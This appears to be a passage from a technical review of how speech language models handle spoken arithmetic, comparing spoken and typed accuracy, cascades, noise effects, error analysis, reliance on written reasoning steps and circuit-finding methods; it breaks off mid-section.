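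The test with random names is weaker than it looks, because a random string works as a name if it is the same each time, whereas a model that hears one person's name in two different ways loses the link between the statements. Much of Phi-4-Multimodal's gap between typed and spoken puzzles may also come from answering without first writing out its reasoning. It wrote out its reasoning for the typed puzzles, but 97% of its replies to the spoken ones were shorter than 30 characters. Anyone comparing typed and spoken sums should therefore check that the replies are of similar length.

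The remedy may also work less well for arithmetic. One model wrote "Cass" for a person called Ka and still solved the puzzle, because the name doesn't affect the answer if the model uses it consistently. But a model that writes 882 for 892 will get the wrong answer even if it calculates correctly from there.

A navigation task in the same experiment is closer to arithmetic, because the model must track coordinates as it follows directions. When told to work through each move, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 80.4% from speech and 80.8% from text, so it seems to have gotten the quantities from both. Phi-4-Multimodal scored 66.4% from speech and 82.0% from text.

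In their layer-wise study, Hsu and colleagues looked at 178 puzzles that Qwen2.5-Omni solved when they were typed but not when they were spoken. A speech recogniser had transcribed 123 of them correctly, so poor recordings can't explain most of the failures. Qwen2.5-Omni may still have misheard words that the recogniser got right, however. Playing the recordings 1.2 times as fast corrected 61 of the 178 answers.

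That is weak evidence that the model had the necessary information all along, because these puzzles have only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer corrects it. In another run with different instructions, merging some of the speech vectors inside the model corrected 99 of 233 such answers. It also lowered overall accuracy on the 1,000 puzzles by 1.5 points, so it must have made at least 114 right answers wrong. Sums would be a better test, because a random disturbance would hardly ever turn a wrong answer of 721 into the correct 731. The faster recording might still make the numbers easier to hear, so it would need its own perception check.

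A more direct test is to ask the model to state the numbers and the answer in one reply, such as "892 minus 161 is 731", and compare its accuracy with when it gives the answer alone. If accuracy rises sharply, the model could recover the digits from the audio but couldn't calculate with them until it had written them down. Restating the problem may also help a little when it is typed, so the experimenter should run the same comparison on typed problems and subtract that gain from the gain for speech.

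### Where Ultravox loses its points

Wei and colleagues carried out part of this procedure on Spoken-MQA. They gave five text models each problem as a Whisper transcript and as correct text. One was Llama-3.1-8B, the text model inside Ultravox. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Problems | Llama, correct text | Llama, Whisper transcript | Ultravox, recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare arithmetic | 70.7 | 67.0 | 45.4 |
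| Single-step word problems | 88.6 | 87.2 | 87.7 |
| Multi-step word problems | 81.6 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| Knowledge problems | 53.2 | 36.4 | 36.6 |

With 273 bare sums, the scores in the top row correspond to about 193, 183 and 124 correct answers. Llama gets 80 sums wrong even when it has the correct text, so mishearing can't explain those errors. Whisper's transcription mistakes lower the number of correct answers by another 10, or 3.7 percentage points. Ultravox gets 59 fewer right than the cascade, or 21.6 points, and this loss must arise somewhere in the direct speech path.

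The 3.7-point figure measures how often Whisper-Large-V3's errors matter, so it doesn't show how many points Ultravox loses to mishearing. Ultravox has a different encoder and no transcript, so it may mishear far more. The 21.6 points could come from mishearing, from numbers that reach Llama in a form it can't calculate with, or from damage to Llama's arithmetic during training. A perception check and a typed test of Ultravox on the same 273 sums would help distinguish these causes.

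The 3.7-point figure is also rough. The same transcripts lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 1.1 points and Gemma-2-9B's by 4.4, a difference of only nine answers.

In the other rows, Ultravox does about as well as the cascade. On knowledge problems, both score about 17 points below Llama given the correct text. Wei and colleagues also gave Llama those problems with the formulas written as a person would say them, and its score fell from 53.2% to 43.4%. So of the 16.8 points the cascade loses, 9.8 come from the spoken wording and 7.0 from recognition errors. They didn't test the spoken wording on the bare sums, so its effect there is unknown.

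The numbers or the volunteers' voices could explain why Ultravox's results differ on the bare sums. Having the synthetic voice read the sums would help show which.

Two further limits apply to the 21.6-point difference. The developers of Ultravox haven't disclosed how they trained it, so its copy of Llama may differ from the one in the cascade. The scores are also totals, which don't show which sums each system got right. All of Ultravox's 124 correct answers could be among the cascade's 183, leaving 59 sums that only the cascade got right. Or the two systems could share as few as 34 correct answers, in which case the cascade alone got 149 sums right and Ultravox alone got 90. The 21.6 points would then be the net result of much larger differences in opposite directions.

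### Do the two systems make the same mistakes?

Billa avoided the problem with totals by comparing speech models with matched cascades question by question. The study covered Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each of the first three had a matched cascade using Whisper. The main tasks were sorting news stories into four topics, judging whether a text was positive or negative, answering five-option commonsense questions, and identifying emotions and sarcasm in television dialogue.

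Billa hypothesizes that when the words alone determine the answer, a speech model and its matched cascade should agree on individual questions, including the ones they get wrong. Two systems that both answer "positive" most of the time will often agree by chance, so Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two systems agree on 90% of questions and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8.

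Ultravox agreed closely with its cascade on news topics (kappa 0.93) and fairly closely on commonsense questions (0.78) and sentiment (0.75). Two cascades with the same text model but recognisers of different quality agreed with each other at 0.93 to 0.98. Ultravox's kappa on commonsense questions was lower, at 0.65, against a cascade with a different text model, so an unmatched comparison would have made the direct speech path look more distinctive than it is. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its own cascade, at 0.54 to 0.85, so results for Ultravox may not carry over to other speech models.

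Shared mistakes are more revealing than shared successes. When Ultravox and its cascade both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. The transcription was correct in 81% of these cases, so those errors came from the text model rather than from mishearing. When both answered a commonsense question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 85% of the time. Some of these errors did come from mishearing, as when both systems took "mountie" for "Amante" and lost the clue that pointed to Canada.

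The same measure would be more powerful for arithmetic, because an arithmetic problem has a practically unlimited number of wrong answers. With four news topics there are only three, so two systems that err at random would match a third of the time. If Ultravox and its cascade both gave 721 for 892 minus 161, they would very probably have made the same mistake. Some slips, such as a dropped carry, are common in unrelated models, so a cascade with a different text model should serve as a baseline.

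Billa then looked for a transcript in Ultravox's internal vectors at the audio positions. He used the logit lens, which finds the written token each vector would produce if the model had to output something there. At the last layer Billa examined, 34% of the decoded tokens appeared in the true transcript. Billa gave this rough text to a separate copy of Llama, as if it were a recogniser's output, and compared Llama's answers with Ultravox's.

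| Task | Kappa, Ultravox and matched cascade | Kappa, Ultravox and Llama with the decoded text | Ultravox's accuracy | Llama's accuracy with the decoded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.93 | 0.94 | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| Commonsense questions | 0.80 | 0.25 | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Sentiment | 0.74 | 0.14 | 84.2% | 51.3% |
| Emotion | 0.56 | 0.15 | 42.1% | 22.4% |

Agreement with the matched cascade differs slightly from the earlier figures because this was a separate run. The decoded text was as good as a real transcript for news topics, since a word like "football" or "stocks" is often enough to identify the topic. It was a poor substitute for commonsense questions, which depend on how their words relate to each other.

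This suggests that Ultravox's results on bare sums may reflect an approximate internal transcript that is good enough to follow a story but loses exact digits. The hypothesis is untested, because Billa's study had no arithmetic task, and there are two reasons to doubt it. First, story problems also need exact numbers, and Ultravox solves 87.7% of the single-step ones, so something about those stories, perhaps their shorter numbers or the surrounding words, would have to help it keep the digits. Second, Ultravox answered twice as many commonsense questions correctly as Llama did from the decoded text, so it must use information that the decoding misses. If the logit lens decoded "892" as "800", Ultravox might still represent the exact number in a form that the lens can't read.

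A fair test would record the same voice reading the same numbers in bare sums and in stories, then decode the digits from each recording. If the decoded digits were wrong in the sums but right in the stories, and if those errors predicted Ultravox's wrong answers, that would support the hypothesis.

Billa also tried removing text information from the models with LEACE, a method that deletes the directions in a model's internal vectors that let a linear classifier predict a given property. When Billa deleted the directions that predicted words in the transcript at nine layers at once, Ultravox's accuracy fell from 82.9% to zero on news topics and from 70.4% to 0.1% on commonsense questions. Deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy at 78.9% and 58.6%, respectively. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy also fell to zero when the text directions were deleted. Billa concludes that both models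 need an internal text representation to answer at all.

The size of the collapse makes this less convincing. Accuracy on sentiment also fell to zero. A model that had merely failed to understand the recording would still be right about half the time by guessing, so these models had probably stopped producing valid answers. Billa also applied the deletion while the models were generating their replies, so it may have disrupted writing as much as understanding. An arithmetic version of the experiment should delete information only at the positions of the spoken numbers and confirm that the model can still answer a typed sum.

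### How large the gap is in mathematics

The gap between spoken and typed accuracy on one kind of question doesn't reliably predict the gap on another. In the layer-wise study by Hsu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy dropped by about 3 points on exam questions and 13 on reasoning puzzles when the questions were spoken. Qwen2-Audio's dropped by 43 points on the exam questions and 2 on the puzzles. Several groups have measured the gap for mathematics, but they don't all compare the same things.

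In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) used the mathematics questions in VoxEval to test three speech models built from Qwen2.5-7B. They compared the speech models' scores with Qwen2.5-7B's scores on typed questions.

| Model | Elementary | High school | College |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, typed | 82.1 | 81.3 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, spoken | 74.3 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
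| Kimi-Audio-7B, spoken | 66.1 | 59.7 | 30.4 |
| TextPro-SLM-7B, spoken | 81.4 | 77.8 | 69.6 |

On six benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio lost only 3 to 4 points on average, so working from speech clearly hurts them more in mathematics. Cui and colleagues' TextPro-SLM loses much less. Its text model receives a written transcript and a single vector that summarizes how the speaker sounded, so for mathematics it is nearly a cascade. Its results suggest that the lack of written tokens causes much of the gap in the other two models.

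However, Cui and colleagues also trained TextPro-SLM to reproduce the original text model's answers, which would have helped it keep its mathematical ability. They also limited the computation to 512 tokens, which would widen the gap if the other models write longer solutions to spoken questions than Qwen2.5-7B does to typed ones. The effect would probably be largest on college problems, which is where the gap is widest.

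Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, measure the gap with a modality recovery rate, which is the speech model's accuracy on spoken questions divided by the original text model's accuracy on typed ones. On two sets of knowledge and science questions, the rate was 92% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 80% for a 7-billion-parameter version of Phi-4-Multimodal. Cascades scored between 90% and 97%.

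They didn't measure arithmetic, but the same calculation works for Spoken-MQA. Ultravox's accuracy on spoken problems is 99% of Llama's on typed ones for single-step word problems and 64% for bare sums, while the cascade reaches 95% for the sums. The rate lets us compare problems of different difficulty, but we can't tell from it, or from the totals, what went wrong.

Wang and colleagues then rewarded the two speech models for correct answers and for reasoning about spoken questions as they did about typed ones. The recovery rate rose to 99% for Qwen2.5-Omni and just over 100% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Despite this, Phi-4-Multimodal's spoken accuracy of 79.8% was still four points below its typed accuracy, because the training had improved its typed answers too.

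The training changed only the text model and left the speech encoder and adapter frozen. Phi-4-Multimodal's spoken accuracy rose by 16.6 points even though its text model received exactly the same audio vectors as before, while its typed accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The audio vectors must therefore have contained much more usable information than the text model had been using. If the same training raised accuracy far more on spoken sums than on typed ones, that would be evidence against the idea that the encoder loses the digits.

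The largest reported gap between text and voice performance comes from *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (VERA), a benchmark by Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025). On 115 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, GPT-5 solved 74.8% in text, and OpenAI's voice system GPT-realtime solved 6.1%. This gap is also the hardest to interpret because the two models are different, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't isolate the effect of speech. They chose the strongest text models as a reference because voice models are designed to respond quickly even when they receive text.

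The conclusion depends on which text model is used as the reference. Lin and colleagues report that the gap is moderate for factual questions and becomes severe for mathematics. With GPT-4o, an older text model, as the reference, the gap is larger on factual questions (10 points) than on mathematics (4 points). GPT-4o solved only 10.4% of the mathematics problems, about five problems more than GPT-realtime. Neither comparison is matched, and eight of the eleven voice systems solved no AIME problems, so the test is too hard to show how much speech lowers their scores.

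A cascade that used GPT-5 for the reasoning solved 59.1% of the problems, 15.7 points less than GPT-5 solved in text. Lin and colleagues attribute most of this gap to a second, smaller model that turned GPT-5's reasoning into spoken replies and introduced inconsistencies. A test of spoken arithmetic can avoid this source of error by asking for written answers.

### What noise can and cannot separate

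Adding background noise to a recording makes the numbers harder to hear without changing the calculation, so it might be a good way to measure how much mishearing matters. Zhang and colleagues added up to four everyday sounds to problems from Spoken-MQA and to recordings for five other tasks. These results are for outdoor sounds, such as children playing and birdsong. The word error rates come from separate recordings of English read aloud, and they can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

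| Sounds added | Qwen3-Omni, word error rate | Qwen3-Omni, mathematics | Qwen3-Omni, spoken questions | GPT-4o-Audio, mathematics | GPT-4o-Audio, spoken questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 91 | 81.0 | 93 | 86.6 |
| One | 5.7% | 63 | 80.8 | 49 | 86.2 |
| Two | 48.4% | 40 | 81.0 | 16 | 86.2 |
| Four | 557.2% | 5 | 73.5 | 3 | 79.2 |

Zhang and colleagues describe a gap between perception and cognition, in which noise harms reasoning far more than recognition. One added sound raised Qwen3-Omni's word error rate by four points but lowered its mathematics score by 28 points.

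Mishearing alone could produce that pattern. Suppose a problem depends on six words, such as those that make up its numbers, and the model mishears each with a probability of 5.7%. It would hear all six correctly about 70% of the time, which would reduce an accuracy of 91% to about 64%, close to the measured 63%. The close match is partly luck, because the error rate comes from different recordings, but it shows that a small rate of mishearing can greatly reduce accuracy when the answer depends on every number. A model can miss many words of a spoken passage and still answer questions about it. Qwen3-Omni still scored 73.5 on spoken questions when its transcripts of equally noisy speech were useless, so some of those questions may need very little of the audio.

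Some of the scores are also questionable. Phi-4-Multimodal solved only 3% of the mathematics problems even without noise, although Wei and colleagues had measured at least 27% accuracy in every category of Spoken-MQA. The scoring accepted only exact numerical matches, so it may have rejected correct answers because of how the model wrote them.

A matched cascade would make the noise test more informative. If its accuracy fell as fast as the speech model's, lost words would be enough to explain the decline. Billa ran a similar comparison on tasks without arithmetic, adding the sound of several people talking as loudly as the speaker. A Whisper cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points across the tasks, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 on sentiment and commonsense questions. None of the speech models was built on the cascade's text model, Qwen2.5-7B, so part of the difference may come from the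 text models. Ultravox may well mishear some of the volunteers' recordings in Spoken-MQA, but this comparison can't establish that.

Removing noise from recordings can make mishearing worse. Qwen2-Audio solved 62% of the mathematics problems with one classroom sound in the background, but only 29% to 55% after each of four noise-reduction programs had processed the recordings. Its word error rate also rose, from 4.2% to between 5.6% and 12.9%, so the programs seem to have removed or distorted parts of the speech along with the noise. Experimenters who want to rule out mishearing should therefore record the problems clearly and leave the recordings unprocessed.

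## Reading the written steps and the wrong answers

A wrong answer can suggest what went wrong. The right answer to "what is 50 plus 27" is 77. An answer of 42 is the sum of 15 and 27, so the model may have mistaken "fifty" for "fifteen". An answer of 23 is 50 minus 27, which suggests the wrong operation. An answer of 87 is correct except that the tens digit is one too high, which suggests an error in adding the tens.

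### Classifying wrong answers

An experimenter should list the likely faults before the test and work out the answer each would produce. Otherwise it is too easy to explain any number afterwards. Here is a possible list for this sum.

| Answer | Fault it suggests | Another fault with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | Heard "fifteen" | Heard "fifty" but wrote 15 in its steps |
| 23 | Subtracted | Heard "minus" |
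| 87 | Added one too many in the tens | Heard "sixty", or "thirty-seven" |
| 67 | Added one too few in the tens | Heard "forty", or "seventeen" |
| 1,350 | Multiplied | Heard "times" |
| 5,027 | Joined the two numbers | Missed the word "plus" |

Each label is evidence for a fault, but not proof, because every answer in the table has at least two possible causes. In a word problem, a misleading keyword could also produce 23. Choosing different numbers can't remove all the ambiguity, because adding one too many in the tens column always gives the same result as adding correctly with an operand that is ten too large.

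Some causes of a wrong answer are more likely than others. Bie and colleagues found that text models usually make carrying mistakes where a column adds up to 9 or 10. The units in 50 + 27 add up to only 7, so a false carry would be unusual. An answer of 87 may well come from mishearing "fifty" as "sixty". A perception check and a typed copy of the sum would help decide between the two causes.

Changing one number in a problem can also test the label given to an error. "Fifty" sounds like "fifteen", but "fifty-two" doesn't sound like any number in the teens. If a model often gives the answer that would be correct for 15 when the problem contains 50, but makes no similar mistake with 52, mishearing becomes a much better explanation.

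Wrong answers can also match a label by chance. The table lists six wrong answers, four of which have two digits, so a model guessing randomly among two-digit numbers would match one of them about 4% of the time. Such matches are rarer with longer answers. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment, meaning the model had shifted one number sideways before adding, only if the answer's first six digits matched the shifted sum. Even with shifts of up to ten places allowed in either direction, a random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

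The rule for carrying errors is looser, because it checks only whether the first wrong digit from the left could come from a mistaken carry out of a column that adds up to 9 or 10. A digit that was off by one for an unrelated reason would fit this rule about one time in ten.

Misalignment and carrying errors together covered 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's, far more than chance would produce. Of these answers, 8,081 fitted only misalignment, 9,347 fitted only a carrying error, and 543 fitted both. Bie and colleagues counted the 543 as misalignment only because they checked for misalignment first. In speech, misalignment could also come from mishearing, since a model that mishears "four thousand" as "four hundred" puts the 4 in the wrong column.

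### Checking answers against each other

An experimenter can also ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. This requires no access to the model's internals. Each question should go in a separate conversation so that the model can't copy its earlier answer.

Swapping the operands shouldn't change a sum, so 27 + 50 should give the same answer as 50 + 27. Adding one to an operand should raise the sum by one. In multiplication, raising 27 to 28 should add 50 to the product of 50 and 27. To check a sum by subtraction, the experimenter takes the model's answer to 50 + 27 and asks the model to subtract 27 from it. The reply should be 50.

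Here is what three kinds of model might answer.

| Spoken question | Adds correctly | Hears "fifteen" but adds correctly | Only estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 plus 27 | 77 | 42 | Perhaps 75 |
| 27 plus 50 | 77 | 42 | Perhaps 80 |
| 50 plus 28 | 78 | 43 | Perhaps 75 |
| The first answer minus 27 | 50 | 15 | Perhaps 50 |

The three wrong sums in the middle column are good evidence that the model adds. Its answer stays the same when the operands are swapped and rises by one when either operand rises by one. The subtraction also gives the number the model probably heard. Ordinary scoring would give this model zero on all three sums, the same as a model that guessed.

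Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model computes its answers either. A model that had memorized the sums of all two-digit numbers would pass them, so the numbers should be too long to memorize. A model could also pass the swap test by ignoring word order, as the keyword-based solver in Patel and colleagues' study did. Subtraction can reveal that shortcut because swapping the numbers changes the answer from 23 (50 − 27) to −23 (27 − 50).

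Failure rates also need to be compared with a baseline. If a model gets 90% of sums right and its errors are independent, it will get both answers in a swapped pair right only 81% of the time, so it would give inconsistent answers to nearly a fifth of the pairs even without using any surface cue. A failed subtraction check shows only that the model misheard the problem or got the sum or the subtraction wrong.

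### What steps do for speech models

When a model writes intermediate steps, an experimenter can look for the error in them. For example, if the spoken problem is "50 + 27" and the model writes "15 + 27 = 42", it has the wrong operand but adds correctly.

In *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, Shih, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of Moshi, an openly available model that can listen and speak at the same time, and tested them on spoken GSM8K problems.

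| Version of Moshi | Correct answers on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Original | 8.7% |
| Trained to answer without steps | 3.5% |
| Trained to speak its steps | 17.2% |
| Trained to write its steps silently | 17.5% |

The scores are low by current standards, but training on the same problems without steps made Moshi worse, so practice on the problems can't explain the improvement. Shih and colleagues noticed that the original model had often reasoned aloud before its correct answers, and that training it to answer directly stopped this.

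Written and spoken steps worked almost equally well, with a difference of about four problems out of 1,319. The written steps were much shorter, averaging 119 tokens against 369. Moshi produces matching text tokens for everything it says, so the similar results don't show that a model can calculate in sound alone.

Every version was less accurate on problems whose reference solutions had more steps. As with longer numbers, the cause is unclear, because problems with more steps require a model to process more speech as well as do more calculation.

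Part of the benefit may come from writing down the question. Another version of Moshi, trained on a wider range of reasoning tasks, scored 16.1% on GSM8K when it transcribed the user's words before reasoning and 12.2% without the transcription. The 3.9-point difference is over half of its gain over the original model, which fits the idea that a spoken number becomes easier to use once the model writes it as text.

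A model may not always need to write the transcript, though. In *Efficient Chain-of-Modality Reasoning via Progressive Compression for Spoken Language Models*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to transcribe the question and reason in full, then trained it to drop the transcript and shorten its reasoning. For a problem about buying another apple, the shortened steps were "two apples one more". On four sets of spoken word problems, the model's accuracy was 21% higher than without explicit reasoning and 3% higher than with full reasoning, and it used 40% of the text tokens. The model evidently didn't need full sentences to benefit from the steps.

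*STITCH* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison. It tested versions of GLM-4-Voice, a model that produces text and speech in alternating chunks, that were trained for the study, using five sets of spoken word problems. The version that wrote out all its reasoning before speaking averaged 79.12% accuracy, 16.14 percentage points higher than a version trained without reasoning.

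Those two versions were trained differently, so Chiang and colleagues also trained a single model that could answer with or without written steps, depending on the instruction. It scored 67.41% without steps and 77.47% with them. Since the weights were identical, the ten-point difference must come from writing the steps. The gain was 24.9 points on GSM8K, which needs several operations per problem, but only 1.8 points on SinglEq, which has simpler problems.

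None of these three studies tested bare arithmetic, but Wu and colleagues' model gained even more from reasoning on the long sums in Spoken-MQA.

### Copying the last number

Even if a model does better with written steps because it uses them to calculate, its final answer could depend on very little of what it wrote. Liu tested this in *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) with three small text models of one to two billion parameters. Liu took GSM8K problems that each model had solved, edited the model's written steps, and gave them back to it followed by the marker that GSM8K uses before a final answer, so that the model had to answer immediately.

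The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The rows use slightly different subsets of the problems.

| Steps the model received | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| All numbers wrong except the final answer | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| All numbers wrong | 7.9 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| Correct steps, final answer replaced by a wrong number | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
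| Correct steps, cut off before the final answer | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| No steps | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Corrupting the intermediate numbers made almost no difference as long as the right answer remained. Replacing the right answer sharply lowered the score, even though the reasoning before it was correct. Qwen copied the wrong number 92% of the time, Llama 91% and Gemma 57%. Gemma's scores are low throughout, partly because it handled the test format badly.

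In the fifth row, where the wrong number was removed, Qwen got 39.9% of the problems right from the same correct steps. About three-quarters of the problems that the models recovered this way needed only one more operation. The models could sometimes do that operation, but they copied the wrong number when it was present.

The wording around the number mattered as well as its position. When Liu added a wrong number after the correct solution and introduced it with "the answer is", Qwen and Llama copied it almost 90% of the time. Qwen copied a bare number 45% of the time and Llama 26%. When "Note" introduced the number, the rates were 21% for Qwen and 34% for Llama. So the models relied on text near the end that resembled an answer.

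Liu also let the models solve 500 problems freely. The final answer matched the last number in the steps at least 96% of the time, and at least 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. This is weaker evidence than the edited steps, because a model that calculated carefully, made a mistake and reported the result would produce the same match.

Copying the answer from the written steps also doesn't show that the model failed to compute it. A person who works out a long sum on paper also copies the last line. Liu studied only how the models got from finished steps to an answer, not how they produced those steps. The models may have arrived at the right number at the end of the steps through exact computation, recall or a lucky error.

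On a benchmark scored by final answer, such as Spoken-MQA, a correct answer doesn't show that the model's written steps were correct or that they led to the answer. A better record would include whether each written calculation is correct, whether the operands match those in the recording, and whether the final answer matches the last number in the steps.

The result may not apply to most speech models, which use larger text models. Liu found that Llama-3.1-8B, the text model in Ultravox, copied an added wrong number between 4.5% and 31.7% of the time, depending on the kind of number. Corrupting its intermediate numbers lowered accuracy by about 20 points, so its answers depended on more than the last line.

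However, *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found much more copying in models of about this size. Garcia gave text models worked solutions from GSM8K that ended in a line stating the answer. Qwen3-8B got 35.3% right when the reasoning was correct but the last line was wrong, and 98.7% when the reasoning was wrong but the last line was correct.

The two studies differ most on Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the wrong number in 9.5% of Liu's tests and all of Garcia's. Liu kept the model's own correct answer and added a wrong one after it, while Garcia replaced the closing statement of somebody else's solution. How often a model copies the wrong number therefore seems to depend heavily on how the experimenter presents the conflict.

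In Garcia's tests, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 followed the wrong line 30% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 1%. Size probably explains some of this decline, but the 7B models were given a more forceful wrong line.

Garcia also shows how this can mislead an experimenter into thinking that the most important steps come last. Corrupting the last third of a solution cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, but only from 96% to 92% after Garcia removed the line stating the answer. Copying may also explain why, in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), shuffling the lines of a finished solution lowered reasoning models' accuracy by less than half a point.

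### When the steps matter

If a model can keep writing after an altered step, it has a chance to correct the error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed a number in one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B carried the error through to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on harder problems with long strings of arithmetic. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were about 12% and 78%.

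Jia and Mu conclude that written steps are decorative on easy problems and that models reason through them on hard ones. "Decorative" may be too strong. The model still has the original question, so when it ignores an altered number in its steps, it may have detected the conflict with the question and recalculated, which would mean it was using the steps and checking them. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that larger models withstand arithmetic errors in their steps much better than small ones, which could likewise mean that they depend less on the steps or that they are better at correcting them.

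Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a task in which an altered step is much harder to repair. Four letters sit in four boxes, and the model writes the new arrangement after each of up to 24 swaps. Xin replaced one of the written arrangements with a different valid one. To recover the correct arrangement, a model would have to repeat every earlier swap without writing anything down.

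The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, continued correctly from the false arrangement 16% to 18% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Small models often lose track of the boxes even without a false arrangement, but the difference remained when Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to that point. Without written steps, even the largest models did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps.

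Larger models can depend more on their written steps if the task is too long for them to do without writing. On easier tasks, they have other ways to reach the answer. This fits Jia and Mu's results, and it means an experimenter should first check whether a model can solve the same problems without steps.

Long multiplication is a suitable way to test whether a model computes from its written steps. To multiply 347 by 268, a model might write the partial products 69,400, 20,820 and 2,776, which sum to 92,996. If the experimenter changes 20,820 to 20,920, a model that adds the written products will get 93,096, while one that recalculates will get 92,996. A model that had to answer immediately and copied the last number would output 2,776. An answer of 93,096 would be wrong, but good evidence that the model had used its steps to compute.

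### Editing the steps of speech models

Nobody appears to have run Liu's tests on spoken arithmetic. The closest experiment is by Chiang and colleagues, who replaced the silent reasoning of one version of their speech model with reasoning from four text models. Reasoning from stronger text models generally made the spoken answers more accurate, and reasoning from the weakest, Llama-3.2-1B, made them less accurate. The spoken answers therefore depended on the content of the steps. The experiment doesn't show whether they depended on the calculations or only on the last number, because better reasoning also ends in the right number more often.

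Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) edited the steps written by Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 more systematically in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, using questions about things such as animal sounds and speakers' emotions. Rewording the steps hardly ever changed the answer, but cutting them short, adding mistakes or replacing them with filler text often did. The researchers take this as a sign that the answers follow from the reasoning. Garcia's objection applies here too, since cutting off the end of the steps may remove a statement of the answer.

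Their other results give a reason to compare the steps with the recording. When the audio was silent, Audio Flamingo 3 still wrote reasoning similar to its original, with an average similarity of 3.65 out of 5 on one set of questions. A speech model could likewise write a correct calculation with numbers that nobody said. Mousavi and colleagues also added a voice that repeated a wrong answer, and Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on animal sounds fell from about 75 to 25%. An arithmetic version could add a voice saying "the answer is 87" after "what is 50 plus 27", to test whether models copy a spoken number as readily as a written one.

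The multiplication test would also work with speech. The experimenter would play the question, begin the model's written reply with the altered partial products and let the model continue, then repeat the test with the question typed. If the model corrected the false product after the typed question but followed it after the spoken one, it could probably do the multiplication but couldn't use the spoken operands well enough to check its work.

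## Evidence from inside the models

If a speech language model answers "43" to "what is 26 plus 17" without writing any steps, the only record of how it reached the answer is inside the model. With an open model, researchers can store the internal values, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. Nearly all such work on arithmetic uses typed questions, but it is still relevant to speech because a speech language model sends its audio vectors through a text-trained model of the same kind.

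### How researchers find a circuit

A text model processes its tokens in a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's position to another. Thousands of neurons, units that each output a single value, then transform the information at each position. A circuit is the set of attention heads and neurons that a model uses for a given task.

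*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* located circuits by activation patching. The researchers gave a model one question, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored its activations, the values its units produced. They then gave it another, such as "226 − 68 =", and replaced one component's activation with the stored one. If the swap makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component matters for the calculation. They repeated this for each component over many pairs of questions.

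The score for a component is ½[(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)], where r is the right answer (158), r′ is the answer to the other question (38), and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the swap. A component with no effect scores zero. If the swap lowers the probability of 158 from 90% to 60% and raises that of 38 from 1% to 3%, the score is ½(2 + 0.5) = 1.25.

Testing every neuron this way takes too long in a large model, so many researchers estimate the effects instead. Attribution patching multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two questions by a gradient, the rate at which the model's preference between the answers changes with that activation. According to *The Validation Gap* (2025), exact patching typically takes three forward runs to score one component, while a common version of the estimate scores all the components with two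 forward runs and one backward run.

Finally, the researchers test the circuit as a whole by replacing everything outside it with average activations and measuring how strongly the model still favors the right answer. In Llama 3 8B, the arithmetic circuit alone preserved 96% of that preference.

Patching can miss units that do the same job, because changing any one of them alone may have no effect. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that, under certain mathematical assumptions, patching one site at a time can't detect 30% of the dimensions along which the effects of two sites could vary, or 71% for five sites. Most of these studies also use only questions that the model answers correctly, so the circuits they find explain its correct answers better than its errors.

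### A bag of heuristics

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. From about layer 16 on, neurons at that position raise the scores of possible answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, are enough for each operation.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple numeric pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first operand is even or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* calls the combination a "bag of heuristics".

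The table shows how this could work for 26 + 17, with three patterns that each add one point to the answers that fit.

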